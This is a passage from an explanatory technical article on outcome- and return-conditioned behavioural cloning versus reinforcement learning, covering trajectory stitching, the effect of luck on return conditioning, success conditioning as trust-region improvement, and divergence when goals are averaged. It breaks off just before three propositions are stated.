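# Return-conditioned and hindsight imitation on unseen skills: the evidence that it falls short of reinforcement learning

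## What is imitated, and what counts as an unseen skill

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act from rewards, which are numbers that score how well its behaviour turned out. In imitation learning, which is simpler, the system copies actions from recordings of behaviour. Since 2019 several research groups have tried to get the benefits of RL from imitation alone. They take recorded behaviour of any quality, label each recording with whatever it achieved, and train a policy (the rule that picks actions) to reproduce the recorded actions given that label. A user can then give the policy a label for the outcome they want, and it acts on that label. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) called these methods outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning (OCBC) in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*.

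OCBC policies do well on many standard tasks but struggle when a user requests an outcome that no single recording achieved. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists difficulty with trajectory stitching, which means joining parts of different recordings into a new solution, as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer, the best-known OCBC model. Researchers disagree about whether this limitation is inherent to the method or could be fixed with better data or larger networks.

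### One courier, three rides

Suppose a courier's phone logs every ride through a town. The courier's position is the *state*, the choice of road is the *action*, and the full sequence of states and actions in one ride is a *trajectory*. The courier's habits are the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced the data.

A courier's log holds three rides. On Monday the courier left the depot, A, by the north road, crossed a bridge and arrived at B. On Tuesday the courier left A by the east road and reached D, a dead end. On Wednesday the courier rode from B to C. A customer wants a parcel taken from A to C. No ride in the log makes that trip, but anyone reading it can work out the route by joining Monday's ride to Wednesday's.

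A ride earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the requested place and 0 for every other stretch of road. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, and most RL methods multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a ride that arrives on its third stretch of road has a return of 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action and then following a given policy. If the parcel is going to C, the north road at A has a Q-value of 0.81 if the courier rides sensibly afterwards. The east road has a Q-value of 0.

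### Copying actions with the outcome attached

Behavioural cloning (BC) ignores rewards. It trains the policy by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the recorded action as the correct answer. Trained on the courier's log, the policy is useless at A because it goes north half the time and east half the time, whatever the destination.

OCBC adds the outcome as a second input. The outcome labels come from *hindsight relabelling*, which labels each ride with the place the courier actually reached. If the courier sets out for B but takes a wrong turn and ends up at D, the method stores the ride as a successful demonstration of how to reach D. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) made the technique popular with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored had the net been further to the right. The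 idea goes back at least to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993.

Written out, the OCBC objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

average of log π(a | s, g), over triples (s, a, g) from the relabelled data,

where s is a state, a is the action that the recording shows in that state, and g is an outcome that the same recording reached later. One training step on Monday's ride goes like this:

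1. Draw a ride from the log: A, north, bridge, straight on, B.
2. Draw a moment in it, say the start. This gives s = A and a = north.
3. Draw a later state from the same ride as the goal. It could be the bridge or B; take B.
4. Compute log π(north | A, B). If the untrained policy gives each road a probability of 0.5, the value is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
5. Adjust the network's weights so that this number rises. Once the policy gives north a probability of 0.9, the value is about −0.11, and at certainty it would be 0.

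Methods differ in how they choose the goal in step 3. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) picks it uniformly from the later states of the recording, while a 2022 analysis by Eysenbach and colleagues weights the choice by the discount factor, so that nearby states come up more often. The outcome can also be a reward total instead of a place. In return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL), as *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) calls it, g is the total reward of the trajectory, and the rest of the objective stays the same.

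The three rides produce five triples. Monday gives (A, north, bridge), (A, north, B) and (bridge, straight on, B), Tuesday gives (A, east, D), and Wednesday gives (B, onwards, C). None has state A with goal C, so the objective does not constrain π( · | A, C), the policy's choice at the depot when the parcel is for C. A neural network will still output probabilities for that input, but they depend on how it generalises from these five triples.

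Relabelling alone does not cause this gap. Andrychowicz and colleagues feed their relabelled data to a conventional RL algorithm that learns Q-values. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) contrasts this with goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which drops the reward-maximising step and imitates the relabelled rides directly. The paper also points to a loss of information. After Tuesday's ride, GCSL has one more example of how to reach D but makes no use of the fact that the east road was a bad way to get to B.

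### The family and the hope behind it

Five methods, all from 2019 or 2021, make up the core of the family.

| Method | Year | Outcome that the policy takes as input | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-down RL | 2019 | Return still wanted, and steps left to get it | Best episodes the agent has produced so far |
| Reward-conditioned policies | 2019 | Return, or the advantage of the action | The agent's own episodes |
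| GCSL | 2019 | A state to reach | The agent's own episodes |
| Decision Transformer | 2021 | Return still wanted, alongside recent states and actions | A fixed dataset |
| RvS | 2021 | A state to reach, or average future reward | A fixed dataset |

The three 2019 methods collect new data as they learn, so even a policy's poor response to a new request adds to the data. The two 2021 methods work in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the dataset is fixed and nothing can be tried out before deployment.

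Upside-down RL takes its name from swapping the roles of rewards and actions. Conventional methods predict the reward an action will bring, whereas Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed taking the desired reward as input and predicting the action. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm and illustrated it with a toy world of four states. In the starting state, one action gives a reward of 2 but leads to a further step with a reward of −1, and the other gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The first action is correct for a requested return of 2 in one step or 1 in two steps, and the second for a return of 1 in one step. In a world this small, the policy is a lookup table. For each state, return and number of steps, it gives the share of matching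 recorded segments that began with each action, and it has no entry if no segment matches. Srivastava and colleagues replace the table with a neural network partly for this reason. Their analogy is a player who has hit a ball a few times and can infer that a harder hit will send it off faster.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, argued that a mediocre recording, though a poor guide to getting the highest reward, is a correct example of how to get a mediocre one. A policy can therefore learn from every recording, and the hope is that it will generalise to larger returns than it was trained on. They also reported that a significant gap remained between their method and the best RL algorithms of the time. Their stronger variant conditions on the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Computing the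 advantage requires a learned value function, so this variant loses some of the simplicity that made the idea attractive.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to fixed datasets and to the transformer, the network architecture behind large language models. The model reads a sequence of states, actions and returns still to be earned, and predicts the next action. At test time a user sets a target return, and after each step the program lowers the target by the reward just received. RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning) then simplified the method to a small feedforward network that takes the state and the outcome as input, and it performed about as well as far more complex methods on the usual benchmarks.

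As late as 2004, Barto and Dietterich wrote of turning an RL problem into a supervised one that "in general, there is no way to do this". Much of the appeal of trying it anyway was practical. Supervised learning is stable and improves with more data and computing power, whereas deep RL is sensitive to small changes in settings and its results are hard to reproduce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe this line of work as an attempt to make deep RL behave like supervised learning. OCBC needs no value function, and a programmer can implement it without writing a reward function. Chen and colleagues add that, with a fixed dataset, a method that learns a value function and picks the actions with the highest estimates tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated, and it gets no new experience to correct the mistake. Imitation avoids this problem because it never maximises over a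 learned estimate.

Some early evidence also suggested that imitation could improve on the behavior it copied. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a small graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal node. When they then had it generate the highest possible return at each node, it produced shortest paths. They interpreted this as policy improvement without dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values on which most RL relies. Later researchers have disputed how far this result generalizes.

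### How value travels from C back to A

Dynamic programming solves the courier's problem easily, and the reason is the core of the comparison with OCBC. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* updates the value of each action from the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the state it led to:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (best current Q-value in the next state).

Every value starts at 0, and the goal is C. Wednesday's ride from B arrived at C, so the road out of B gets a value of 1. Monday's stretch from the bridge to B earned no reward, but the best action at B is now worth 1, so the stretch gets a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The north road at A led to the bridge, so its value becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Tuesday's east road led to D, and the log shows no road onward from there, so its value stays at 0. A policy that picks the road with the higher value goes north. The calculation could combine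 stretches of road from different days, without any single ride from A to C.

*Monte Carlo (MC) learning* sets Q(s, a) to the return that followed action a over the rest of the recording. Monday's ride never arrived at C, so for that goal the north road at A gets 0, the same as the east road, and the courier has no basis for choosing between them. OCBC resembles MC learning in that it also labels an action only with things that happened later in the same recording.

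The textbook example makes stitching look easier for TD learning than it usually is, because Monday's ride and Wednesday's ride share the point B exactly, which hardly ever happens outside small worlds. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path almost never does. If Monday's ride had stopped a few metres short of where Wednesday's began, the value of 1 could pass between them only if the network assigned similar values to the two spots. So TD learning also depends on generalisation, but it only needs nearby places to have similar values, whereas OCBC needs the network to pick the right road for a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

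### Three things "unseen" can mean

Papers in this field describe quite different failures as failures on "unseen" tasks. A method can handle one kind and fail on another, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement between papers.

The courier's parcel for C is a *new pair of familiar ends*, because the log contains departures from A and arrivals at C, but never in one trajectory. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) call success on such pairs combinatorial generalisation and define it formally as a gap between two distributions of start–goal pairs. They compare it to landing at an unfamiliar airport, where a traveller who can find the taxi stand can get anywhere in the city without having made that particular trip before. More data of the same sort may not help. If one courier rides only from A to B and another only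 from B to C, recording more of their rides will not produce one from A to C.

Ghugare and colleagues also distinguish this ability from two others called stitching. One is making better use of a short route that appears only rarely in the data. The other is evaluating policies different from the one that collected the data, and repeatedly improving on them. Evidence about either of these does not show whether a method can connect A to C. Bortkiewicz and colleagues split the new-pair case into "exact" stitching, where the two recordings meet at a shared waypoint such as B, and "generalised" stitching, where they do not quite meet.

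A *goal outside the data* is one that no recording reaches from any starting point. *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests such goals with a point that moves on a plane by at most one unit per step in each direction. The training goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals lie all the way round that circle and another of radius 20. Stitching two recordings together cannot produce a path to the bottom of the larger circle, but a policy that learns the simple rule of moving towards the goal will reach any point on the plane. Whether a policy learns this rule or memorises the upper half depends on the data and the training method. On this kind of task, imitation can do better than RL methods that guard against overestimated values by staying close to the recorded behaviour.

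The remaining case, a *return higher than any recorded*, applies only to policies conditioned on reward. Suppose the courier's best shift brought in €80 and a user requests €100. The request has no return coverage, which is Brandfonbrener and colleagues' term for the probability that the data contain the return on which the policy is conditioned. Sometimes a request like this is really a new-pair problem. If one courier earned €50 before noon and €30 after, another earned €20 and then €60, and both were at the same place at noon, the better morning and the better afternoon add up to €110. Dynamic programming could find that combined shift. In other cases the higher return requires actions that nobody ever recorded, so combining parts of recorded shifts can't produce it.

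Early results were mixed when the target exceeded the best return in the dataset. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues could set such a target and get a higher score than any recorded episode. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simulated walking robot with mostly poor training data. They found that the performance of RvS fell sharply once the target passed the dataset's best return, while the Decision Transformer's stayed steady. They argued that the transformer could ignore an implausible target because it receives the target as a separate item in the sequence. When they merged the target with the state so that the network could no longer ignore it, the Decision Transformer's performance also dropped. This suggests that much of its earlier steadiness came from ignoring ambitious targets.

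## Proofs about one round of imitation

In experiments like those of Nguyen and colleagues, a policy depends on both the information in the recordings and the guesses a network makes where the recordings have none. Theorists can remove the guesses by assuming that the policy fits the recordings perfectly and that there are enough recordings for every probability to appear as an exact frequency. A failure under these assumptions cannot come from too little data of that kind or too small a network. The proofs below cover a single round of learning, in which the policy imitates a fixed set of recordings and collects no data of its own.

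### What OCBC learns with unlimited data

The OCBC objective favours policies that give high probability to the recorded actions. With unlimited data, the best such policy simply matches the frequencies in the log. Among the recordings that passed through state s and went on to outcome g, it finds the share that took action a, and it takes a with that probability. Bayes' rule rewrites the share as

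π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P_β(g | s, a) / P_β(g | s).

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. P_β(g | s, a) is the probability that outcome g follows when the policy takes a in s, and P_β(g | s) is the same probability averaged over the policy's actions in s. So an action that produces g twice as often as average gets twice its old probability.

In a second town, both roads out of A can lead to B. Of 100 departures from A, 20 went north and 80 went east, and 15 of the northbound rides and 20 of the eastbound ones ended at B. The formula gives north a probability of 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43. North succeeds three times as often as east, but the policy takes it less than half the time because the courier rarely did. Imitation raises the success rate from 35% to 46%, whereas always going north would raise it to 75%.

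An action the courier never took keeps a probability of zero. If an outcome never followed from a state, the fraction becomes 0/0 and the policy is undefined, as happens at the depot when the parcel is for C. The factor P_β(g | s, a) also depends on what the courier usually did after action a, so a good first road gets little weight if the courier then tended to wander off.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, when goals are places and the method samples future states with the discount factor, the probability of g after action a equals the behaviour policy's Q-value for reaching g. OCBC therefore multiplies the old action probabilities by the old policy's Q-values. From this they proved that, for every goal, one round does at least as well as the behaviour policy averaged over all its purposes. They call the comparison "apples-to-oranges", because only the new policy knows the goal, and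 averaging over goals can itself lose performance (see the next section). Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues had already derived the same update in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021), for an older method that copies each action with a weight proportional to its return. They showed that the new policy is strictly better in any state where the old policy's actions differ in Q-value.

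By contrast, when g is a total reward, P_β(g | s, a) is the probability of getting exactly g after action a, and the formula does not include the average return after a. An action that usually yields no reward but occasionally yields a very high one gets a large weight whenever the user requests that high reward.

### When the policy delivers the return that a user requests

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when RCSL can be trusted despite this. Their Theorem 1 covers episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A *conditioning function* f assigns to each state the return that the policy should aim for from there. The theorem has three conditions:

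1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state s₁, the behaviour policy earns exactly f(s₁) with probability at least α_f.
2. **Near-determinism.** In every state, each action has one expected reward and one expected next state, and the environment departs from them with probability at most ε.
3. **Consistency.** The target falls by each reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r when the policy earns r on the way from s to s′.

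Under these conditions,

average of f(s₁) − J(π_f) ≤ ε × (1/α_f + 2) × H²,

where J(π_f) is the average return that the conditioned policy earns. The left side is the shortfall between the request and the delivery.

To prove this, suppose first that ε = 0. The probability that the policy produces a given sequence of actions is a product of Bayes factors, one per step. Consistency makes each factor's numerator equal the next factor's denominator, so they cancel. If the sequence earns the target return, this leaves the behaviour policy's probability of that sequence divided by that policy's probability of earning the target, which coverage ensures is not zero. If the sequence does not earn the target, the product is zero. The policy therefore produces only action sequences that earn exactly the requested return.

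The cancellation fails when the environment is random. Each of the H steps adds an error of up to ε × (1/α_f + 1), and missing the target lowers the return by at most H. The last εH² covers the chance that the environment departs from its usual behavior while the policy is acting. If flukes happen with probability ε and recordings reach the target with probability α_f, then ε/α_f is roughly the largest share of those successes that could have been flukes.

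The bound weakens quickly as fewer recordings achieve the target. With 10 steps, one departure per thousand actions and a target that one recording in ten achieves, it allows a shortfall of 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one recording in a hundred achieves the target, it allows a shortfall of 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

In a fully deterministic environment, the policy is optimal if the user requests the best achievable return from each starting state and some recording in the data already achieves it. The user therefore has to know that return in advance. The theorem covers policies that pick out the best recorded behaviour, but not ones that join two recordings into something better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also built a three-state example in which such joining fails, and a deterministic example in which α_f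 shrinks exponentially with the length of the episode. Classic Q-learning, a form of TD learning, needs the data to cover the relevant states and actions, but it does not need determinism or a known target.

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) loosens the condition that rewards be exact, requiring only that they fall close to a predictable value, so the analysis covers continuous returns. The gap between target and actual return then consists of a small bias, a smooth random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, and a remainder that vanishes faster. The paper also plots the gap for trained models that take a target for safety costs as well as for reward. Some models overshot the cost they were given, some were far too cautious, and some did both at different targets. *How to Provably Improve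 Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) offers an alternative to *consistency*. It conditions on the best return recorded from each state, and proves that with enough recordings this number matches the best return the behaviour policy can produce from there. In a random environment, though, the best recorded return may be the result of luck.

Finite data add a further error. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on this error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recordings, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many. The bound for the practical dynamic-programming algorithm they compare with RCSL shrinks more slowly, with the fifth root. The important difference is that only the RCSL bound contains the factor 1/α_f.

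### Two games of chance

The bound would matter less if actual shortfalls were far below it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with *bandits*, games in which a player pulls one of several arms, receives a reward and stops. Bandits have only one step, so there is nothing to stitch and any failure comes from the conditioning.

The simplest game has one arm, which pays 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing. With ε = 0.1, a user who requests 1 gets 0.1 on average. The shortfall is 0.9 and the bound is 1.2, so the bound is tight up to a small constant. Nobody could do better in that game, however. Two games with a real choice are more telling, again with ε = 0.1:

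| Game | Arm | Behaviour policy's share | Payout | Share after conditioning on a return of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | Steady arm | 50% | 0.9, always | 0% |
| Jackpot | Lucky arm | 50% | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 100% |
| Neglected arm | Good arm | 10% | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 50% |
| Neglected arm | Poor arm | 90% | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 50% |

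In the jackpot game, the behaviour policy earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 on average. A user who wants the best result requests the highest return in the data, which is 1. The steady arm never pays exactly 1, so the Bayes formula gives it probability 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0. The return-conditioned policy therefore always pulls the lucky arm, and the mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Requesting 0.9 would fix this, but the user would need to know to ask for less than the maximum.

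No such fix exists in the neglected-arm game, where the only possible returns are 0 and 1. The behaviour policy succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Each arm accounts for half of those successes, the good arm because it usually succeeds and the bad arm because the behaviour policy pulls it so often. Conditioning on a return of 1 therefore gives a policy that pulls each arm half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, while always pulling the good arm would succeed 90% of the time. Making the game more predictable does not help if the behaviour policy also pulls the good arm proportionally less often. With ε = 0.01, the conditioned policy still succeeds 50% of the time, while always pulling the good arm would succeed 99% of the time.

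The log holds enough information to identify the good arm, and much of it is in the failures. *Learning from Failures* (2026) gives a matching formula for a policy conditioned on failure, which is the action's old probability times its failure rate, divided by the overall failure rate. In the neglected-arm game, the good arm accounts for half the successes but only 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.2% of the failures. Dividing each arm's success-conditioned probability by its failure-conditioned probability cancels the behaviour policy's action probabilities and ranks the arms by success rate.

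Trained networks fail in the same way. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) used a gambling game with one safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose money on average. One gamble pays 1 half the time but has a mean of −2.5. When a player picks at random, a third of the rounds that pay 1 come from this gamble and two thirds from the safe action, so a policy conditioned on 1 averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17. A Decision Transformer trained on 100,000 steps of random play scored −0.02 at its best setting, while Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard offline RL method that learns values, scored 1.0. On a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the return-conditioned model did not improve when its training data grew from 5% of the dataset to all 5 million frames.

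They add that most offline RL benchmarks, including the simulated robots and the Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so, which means strong early scores on them are no evidence that return conditioning can handle luck. The luck problem is also separate from the problem of unseen skills, because the safe action, the good arm and the steady arm all appear many times in the data and the policy still fails to choose them.

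### Imitating success as cautious improvement

Developers of language models routinely generate many answers, keep the correct ones and train on them. This usually helps, even though these results seem to make conditioning on success a poor idea. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explained why it helps by identifying the optimisation problem that the method solves.

Russo's analysis covers tasks that end in success or failure, with no other grades. Let π₀ be the behaviour policy, V(s) its probability of eventual success from state s, and Q(s, a) the same probability after taking action a there. The Bayes formula becomes

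π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

Russo proved that π₊ is the exact solution of a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods, a family that includes the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO, look for the largest improvement available without moving too far from the current policy. They estimate the improvement from the states that the old policy visits, by averaging the advantage (Q − V) of the new policy's actions there. This estimate is accurate only near the old policy, hence the limit on distance. In Russo's result the distance is the *χ² divergence*,

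χ²(π ‖ π₀) = sum over actions of (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a),

added up over states in proportion to how often successful trajectories visit them. The user of a trust-region method normally chooses the limit by hand. Here the data fix it, through a quantity that Russo calls *action-influence*:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / average of Q(s, a))²,

with both taken over the actions that π₀ would choose. Action-influence is large when the choice of action strongly affects the odds of success. It is zero when all the actions are equally good, and also when the behaviour policy always takes the same one.

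In the proof, the estimated improvement of any policy is an inner product of two vectors: the relative change in each action's probability, π/π₀ − 1, and each action's relative advantage, (Q − V)/V. The χ² constraint limits the length of the first vector to that of the second, so the inner product is largest when the two are equal, which gives the Bayes formula.

A further consequence is an identity that holds in every state. The relative advantage of π₊, its χ² distance from π₀ and the action-influence are all the same number. The neglected-arm game is a good check:

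- **Relative improvement.** Success rises from 0.18 to 0.5, and (0.5 − 0.18) / 0.18 ≈ 1.78.
- **Action-influence.** The success rates are 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 with probability 0.9. Their average is 0.18 and their variance is 0.1 × 0.72² + 0.9 × 0.08² = 0.0576, and 0.0576 / 0.18² ≈ 1.78.
- **Distance moved.** The policy goes from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5), and 0.4²/0.1 + 0.4²/0.9 ≈ 1.78.

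In a one-step game, the relative advantage is the whole improvement. In longer tasks, the true improvement from any state is at least as large as the action-influence there, because better choices later add to it. Action-influence is a squared quantity, so it cannot be negative, and exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate.

However, one round can barely improve the policy. In Russo's example, two arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the behaviour policy pulls each half the time. Conditioning on success gives a policy that pulls them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. This closes 1% of the gap to the best possible rate, 0.505. The action-influence is 0.0001. With plenty of data, a method that maximises over estimated values would identify the better arm and pull it every time.

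The χ² divergence also limits how much one round can raise the probability of a rare action. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in 10,000 times and the distance limit is 1. The new policy can then take that action about 1% of the time under χ², compared with about 16% under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is more common in trust-region methods. A skill that appears only as a rare accident in the recordings therefore stays rare after one round, even if it nearly always works.

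Russo sees a practical benefit in this caution. When success conditioning fails, the new policy is nearly identical to the old one, and a developer can measure that without running the policy or labelling new outcomes. The guarantee holds only for the exact policy π₊. For a trained approximation in a deterministic environment, Russo bounds the error in the success rate by the square root of half the excess training loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 gives an error of at most 0.1. The bound is worse in a random environment, because successful recordings reach some states partly by luck, and the policy may seldom reach those states again.

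The guarantee also assumes that the behaviour policy has some chance of success from every state, however small. Whether this holds for the parcel to C depends on how the log was produced. If the courier picks each road by current position alone, a long enough log will contain rides from A through B to C, and imitation will learn from them. If Monday's round always stops at B, the log will contain none. Russo notes that when the data come from a mixture of policies, the state may have to include the history of the ride so far. With that history included, the Monday courier's chance of reaching C is zero, so the theorem does not apply to this hardest version of the stitching problem.

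### Why a higher chance of success can mean a lower return

Russo's guarantee that conditioning on success never makes a policy worse concerns the probability of the event on which the policy conditions. The jackpot game is consistent with this, since conditioning on the highest return, 1, raises the probability of that return from 0.05 to 0.10. The mean return still falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because getting a return of exactly 1 is a poor proxy for the mean return.

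Russo describes a stand-in that is always faithful. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each recording is labelled a success with probability equal to its scaled return. The success rate under these random labels equals the mean scaled return, so a policy that conditions on them cannot lower the mean. The following table covers four events for the jackpot game, where the behaviour policy's mean return is 0.5.

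| Event on which the policy conditions | Share of steady arm afterwards | Probability of the event, before and after | Mean return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return is exactly 1 | 0% | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random label with probability equal to the return | 90% | 0.50 → 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Return is above 0.5 | 91% | 0.55 → 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Return is exactly 0.9 | 100% | 0.50 → 1.00 | 0.90 |

The probability of the event rises in every row, as the theorem requires, and the mean return falls only in the row for the jackpot. The threshold of 0.5 does slightly better than the faithful label. Russo gives an exact formula for the gain from a substitute event as a multiple of the gain from the faithful label. The multiple is the square root of the ratio of the substitute's action-influence to the faithful label's, times the correlation between the advantages that the two criteria assign to the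 actions. For the jackpot event, "exactly 1", the action-influence is 1 against 0.64 for the faithful label, and the correlation is −1, so the multiple is −1.25. The faithful label gains 0.32, so the formula gives a change of −1.25 × 0.32 = −0.4, matching the drop from 0.5 to 0.1.

A more demanding target separates good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, but past some point it starts to select volatile actions over good ones. Russo illustrates this with 100 arms, of which 99 have a mean payout of 0.5 and swing between extremes, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds beat the faithful label by a wide margin, but very high ones do worse than no conditioning.

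### Removing luck from the label

Proposed remedies for the effect of luck on returns change the label given to the policy. Using expected returns as labels would avoid crediting lucky outcomes, but a recording contains only the actual return.

Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a policy reliably achieves a goal if and only if the label gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 1 in the jackpot game fails this test, since it reveals that the lucky arm paid out. Their method, ESPER, tries to produce labels that pass. A network sorts recordings into clusters, and training penalises it whenever the cluster helps a second network predict the next state. ESPER then replaces each recording's return with its cluster's average and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on those averages. If the clusters separate the arms,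 the steady arm is labelled 0.9 and the lucky arm 0.1, so a policy asked for 0.9 chooses the steady arm. Training on these labels also solves the neglected-arm game. In the experiments, ESPER earned the full 1.0 in the gambling game and 0.81 on 2048, where the Decision Transformer earned 0.57 and CQL 0.70. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a decent model of the environment and that the adversarial training can be unstable.

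In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) objected that ESPER does not handle random rewards and that it merges different behaviours that happen to have the same average return. They replaced the return with a learned code for the future of the trajectory, trained under the constraint that it contain no information about rewards or next states beyond what the history and the action already give. At test time they sample many codes, estimate the average return for each, and condition the policy on the best one. If training satisfies the constraint exactly, the estimate equals the policy's actual average return. They tested the neglected-arm game with 1,000 samples and ε from 0.1 to 0.5. At every ε, return conditioning and plain cloning of the successful rounds both split evenly between the arms, while their method came close to the best possible reward.

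Both remedies depend on estimating an average return, which is a step towards the value functions that OCBC was designed to avoid. But they estimate it from whole recordings, as Monte Carlo learning does. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues concede that their method still falls short on stitching, and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), a paper on the Decision Transformer, lists fixes for randomness and for stitching as separate lines of work. No recording takes the parcel from A to C, so there is no return to average and no code to sample.

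## Proofs about many goals and repeated rounds

The one-round guarantees compare the conditioned policy with a behaviour policy that does not know the goal. That comparison suits a fixed log of old rides, but not the methods of 2019, which work in rounds. In each round, the policy tries to reach requested goals, the program relabels each ride with the place it reached, and a new policy learns from the relabelled rides. From the second round on, the old policy also knows the goal, so the new one has to beat a policy with the same information. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the new policy can fail to do this and can get worse with every round.

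### Averaging over goals, then reweighting

Suppose the courier now rides to order. Relabelling discards the order and keeps only the place where the ride ended, so the training data show what the courier did at each junction on average, across all orders:

β(a | s) = sum over goals e of β(a | s, e) × p(e | s).

Here β(a | s, e) is the old policy for goal e, and p(e | s) is the share of visits to s on which the courier was heading for e. Imitation then applies the Bayes formula to this average, multiplying each action's probability by its Q-value for the requested goal. One round of supervised learning has the same effect as both steps, though the program never performs them separately.

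The reweighting step can only improve the policy, because it moves probability towards actions with higher Q-values. But the averaging step mixes the policies for different goals and can erase what the old policy had learned about each goal.

An example with a courier in a foggy town shows the damage. From A, the north road leads to B on 60% of rides and to D on the other 40%, while the east road leads to D on 60% and to B on 40%. Half the orders are for B and half for D. The courier does best by going north for B and east for D, which succeeds 60% of the time.

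| Policy | Chance of going north for B | Chance of going north for D | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect policy for each goal | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| After averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| After reweighting | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

In the last row, the chance of going north for B is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Reweighting improves on the average, consistent with the one-round guarantee, but averaging lowers the success rate by more than reweighting raises it. In another round, the average of 0.6 and 0.4 is again 0.5, so reweighting gives the same two policies and the success rate stays at 0.52.

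This is one setting of an example by Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. They simulated it with 10,000 rides per round. The success rate dropped sharply when they started from the perfect policies, and the policies stopped improving after the first round when they started from random choices. If α is the chance that the right road leads to the right place, the loss compared with perfect policies is (1 − α)(2α − 1), which is 0.08 for α = 0.6 and peaks at 0.125 for α = 0.75. The loss is zero when the roads are perfectly reliable, and also at α = 0.5, where the choice of road makes no difference.

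The 2022 paper by Štrupl and colleagues also contains a more general lemma about a state one step from the end of an episode and two goals whose best actions there do not overlap. If every action has some chance of reaching either goal, the policies cannot converge to optimal ones. If they did, the policy for D would always go east, so the average policy would sometimes go east. Because going east sometimes leads to B, reweighting cannot reduce the probability of going east to zero in the policy for B, so that policy would not be optimal.

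An earlier proof by Ghosh and colleagues, who introduced GCSL, had suggested that the method was safer than this. They showed that its training objective is part of a lower bound on the policy's success rate. But a lower bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls, as happens in the foggy town. Some rides that set out north for B end at D, and relabelling turns them into examples of going north for D. The perfect policy for D gives that action zero probability, so its log-probability score on the relabelled data is minus infinity. Training raises the score and lowers the success rate from 0.60 to 0.52.

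### What the three propositions establish

Eysenbach and colleagues built their own counterexample with a single state, two equally common tasks and a continuous range of actions. After one round of OCBC, the returns were about 13% lower than those of the initial policies. They used this example to support three propositions:

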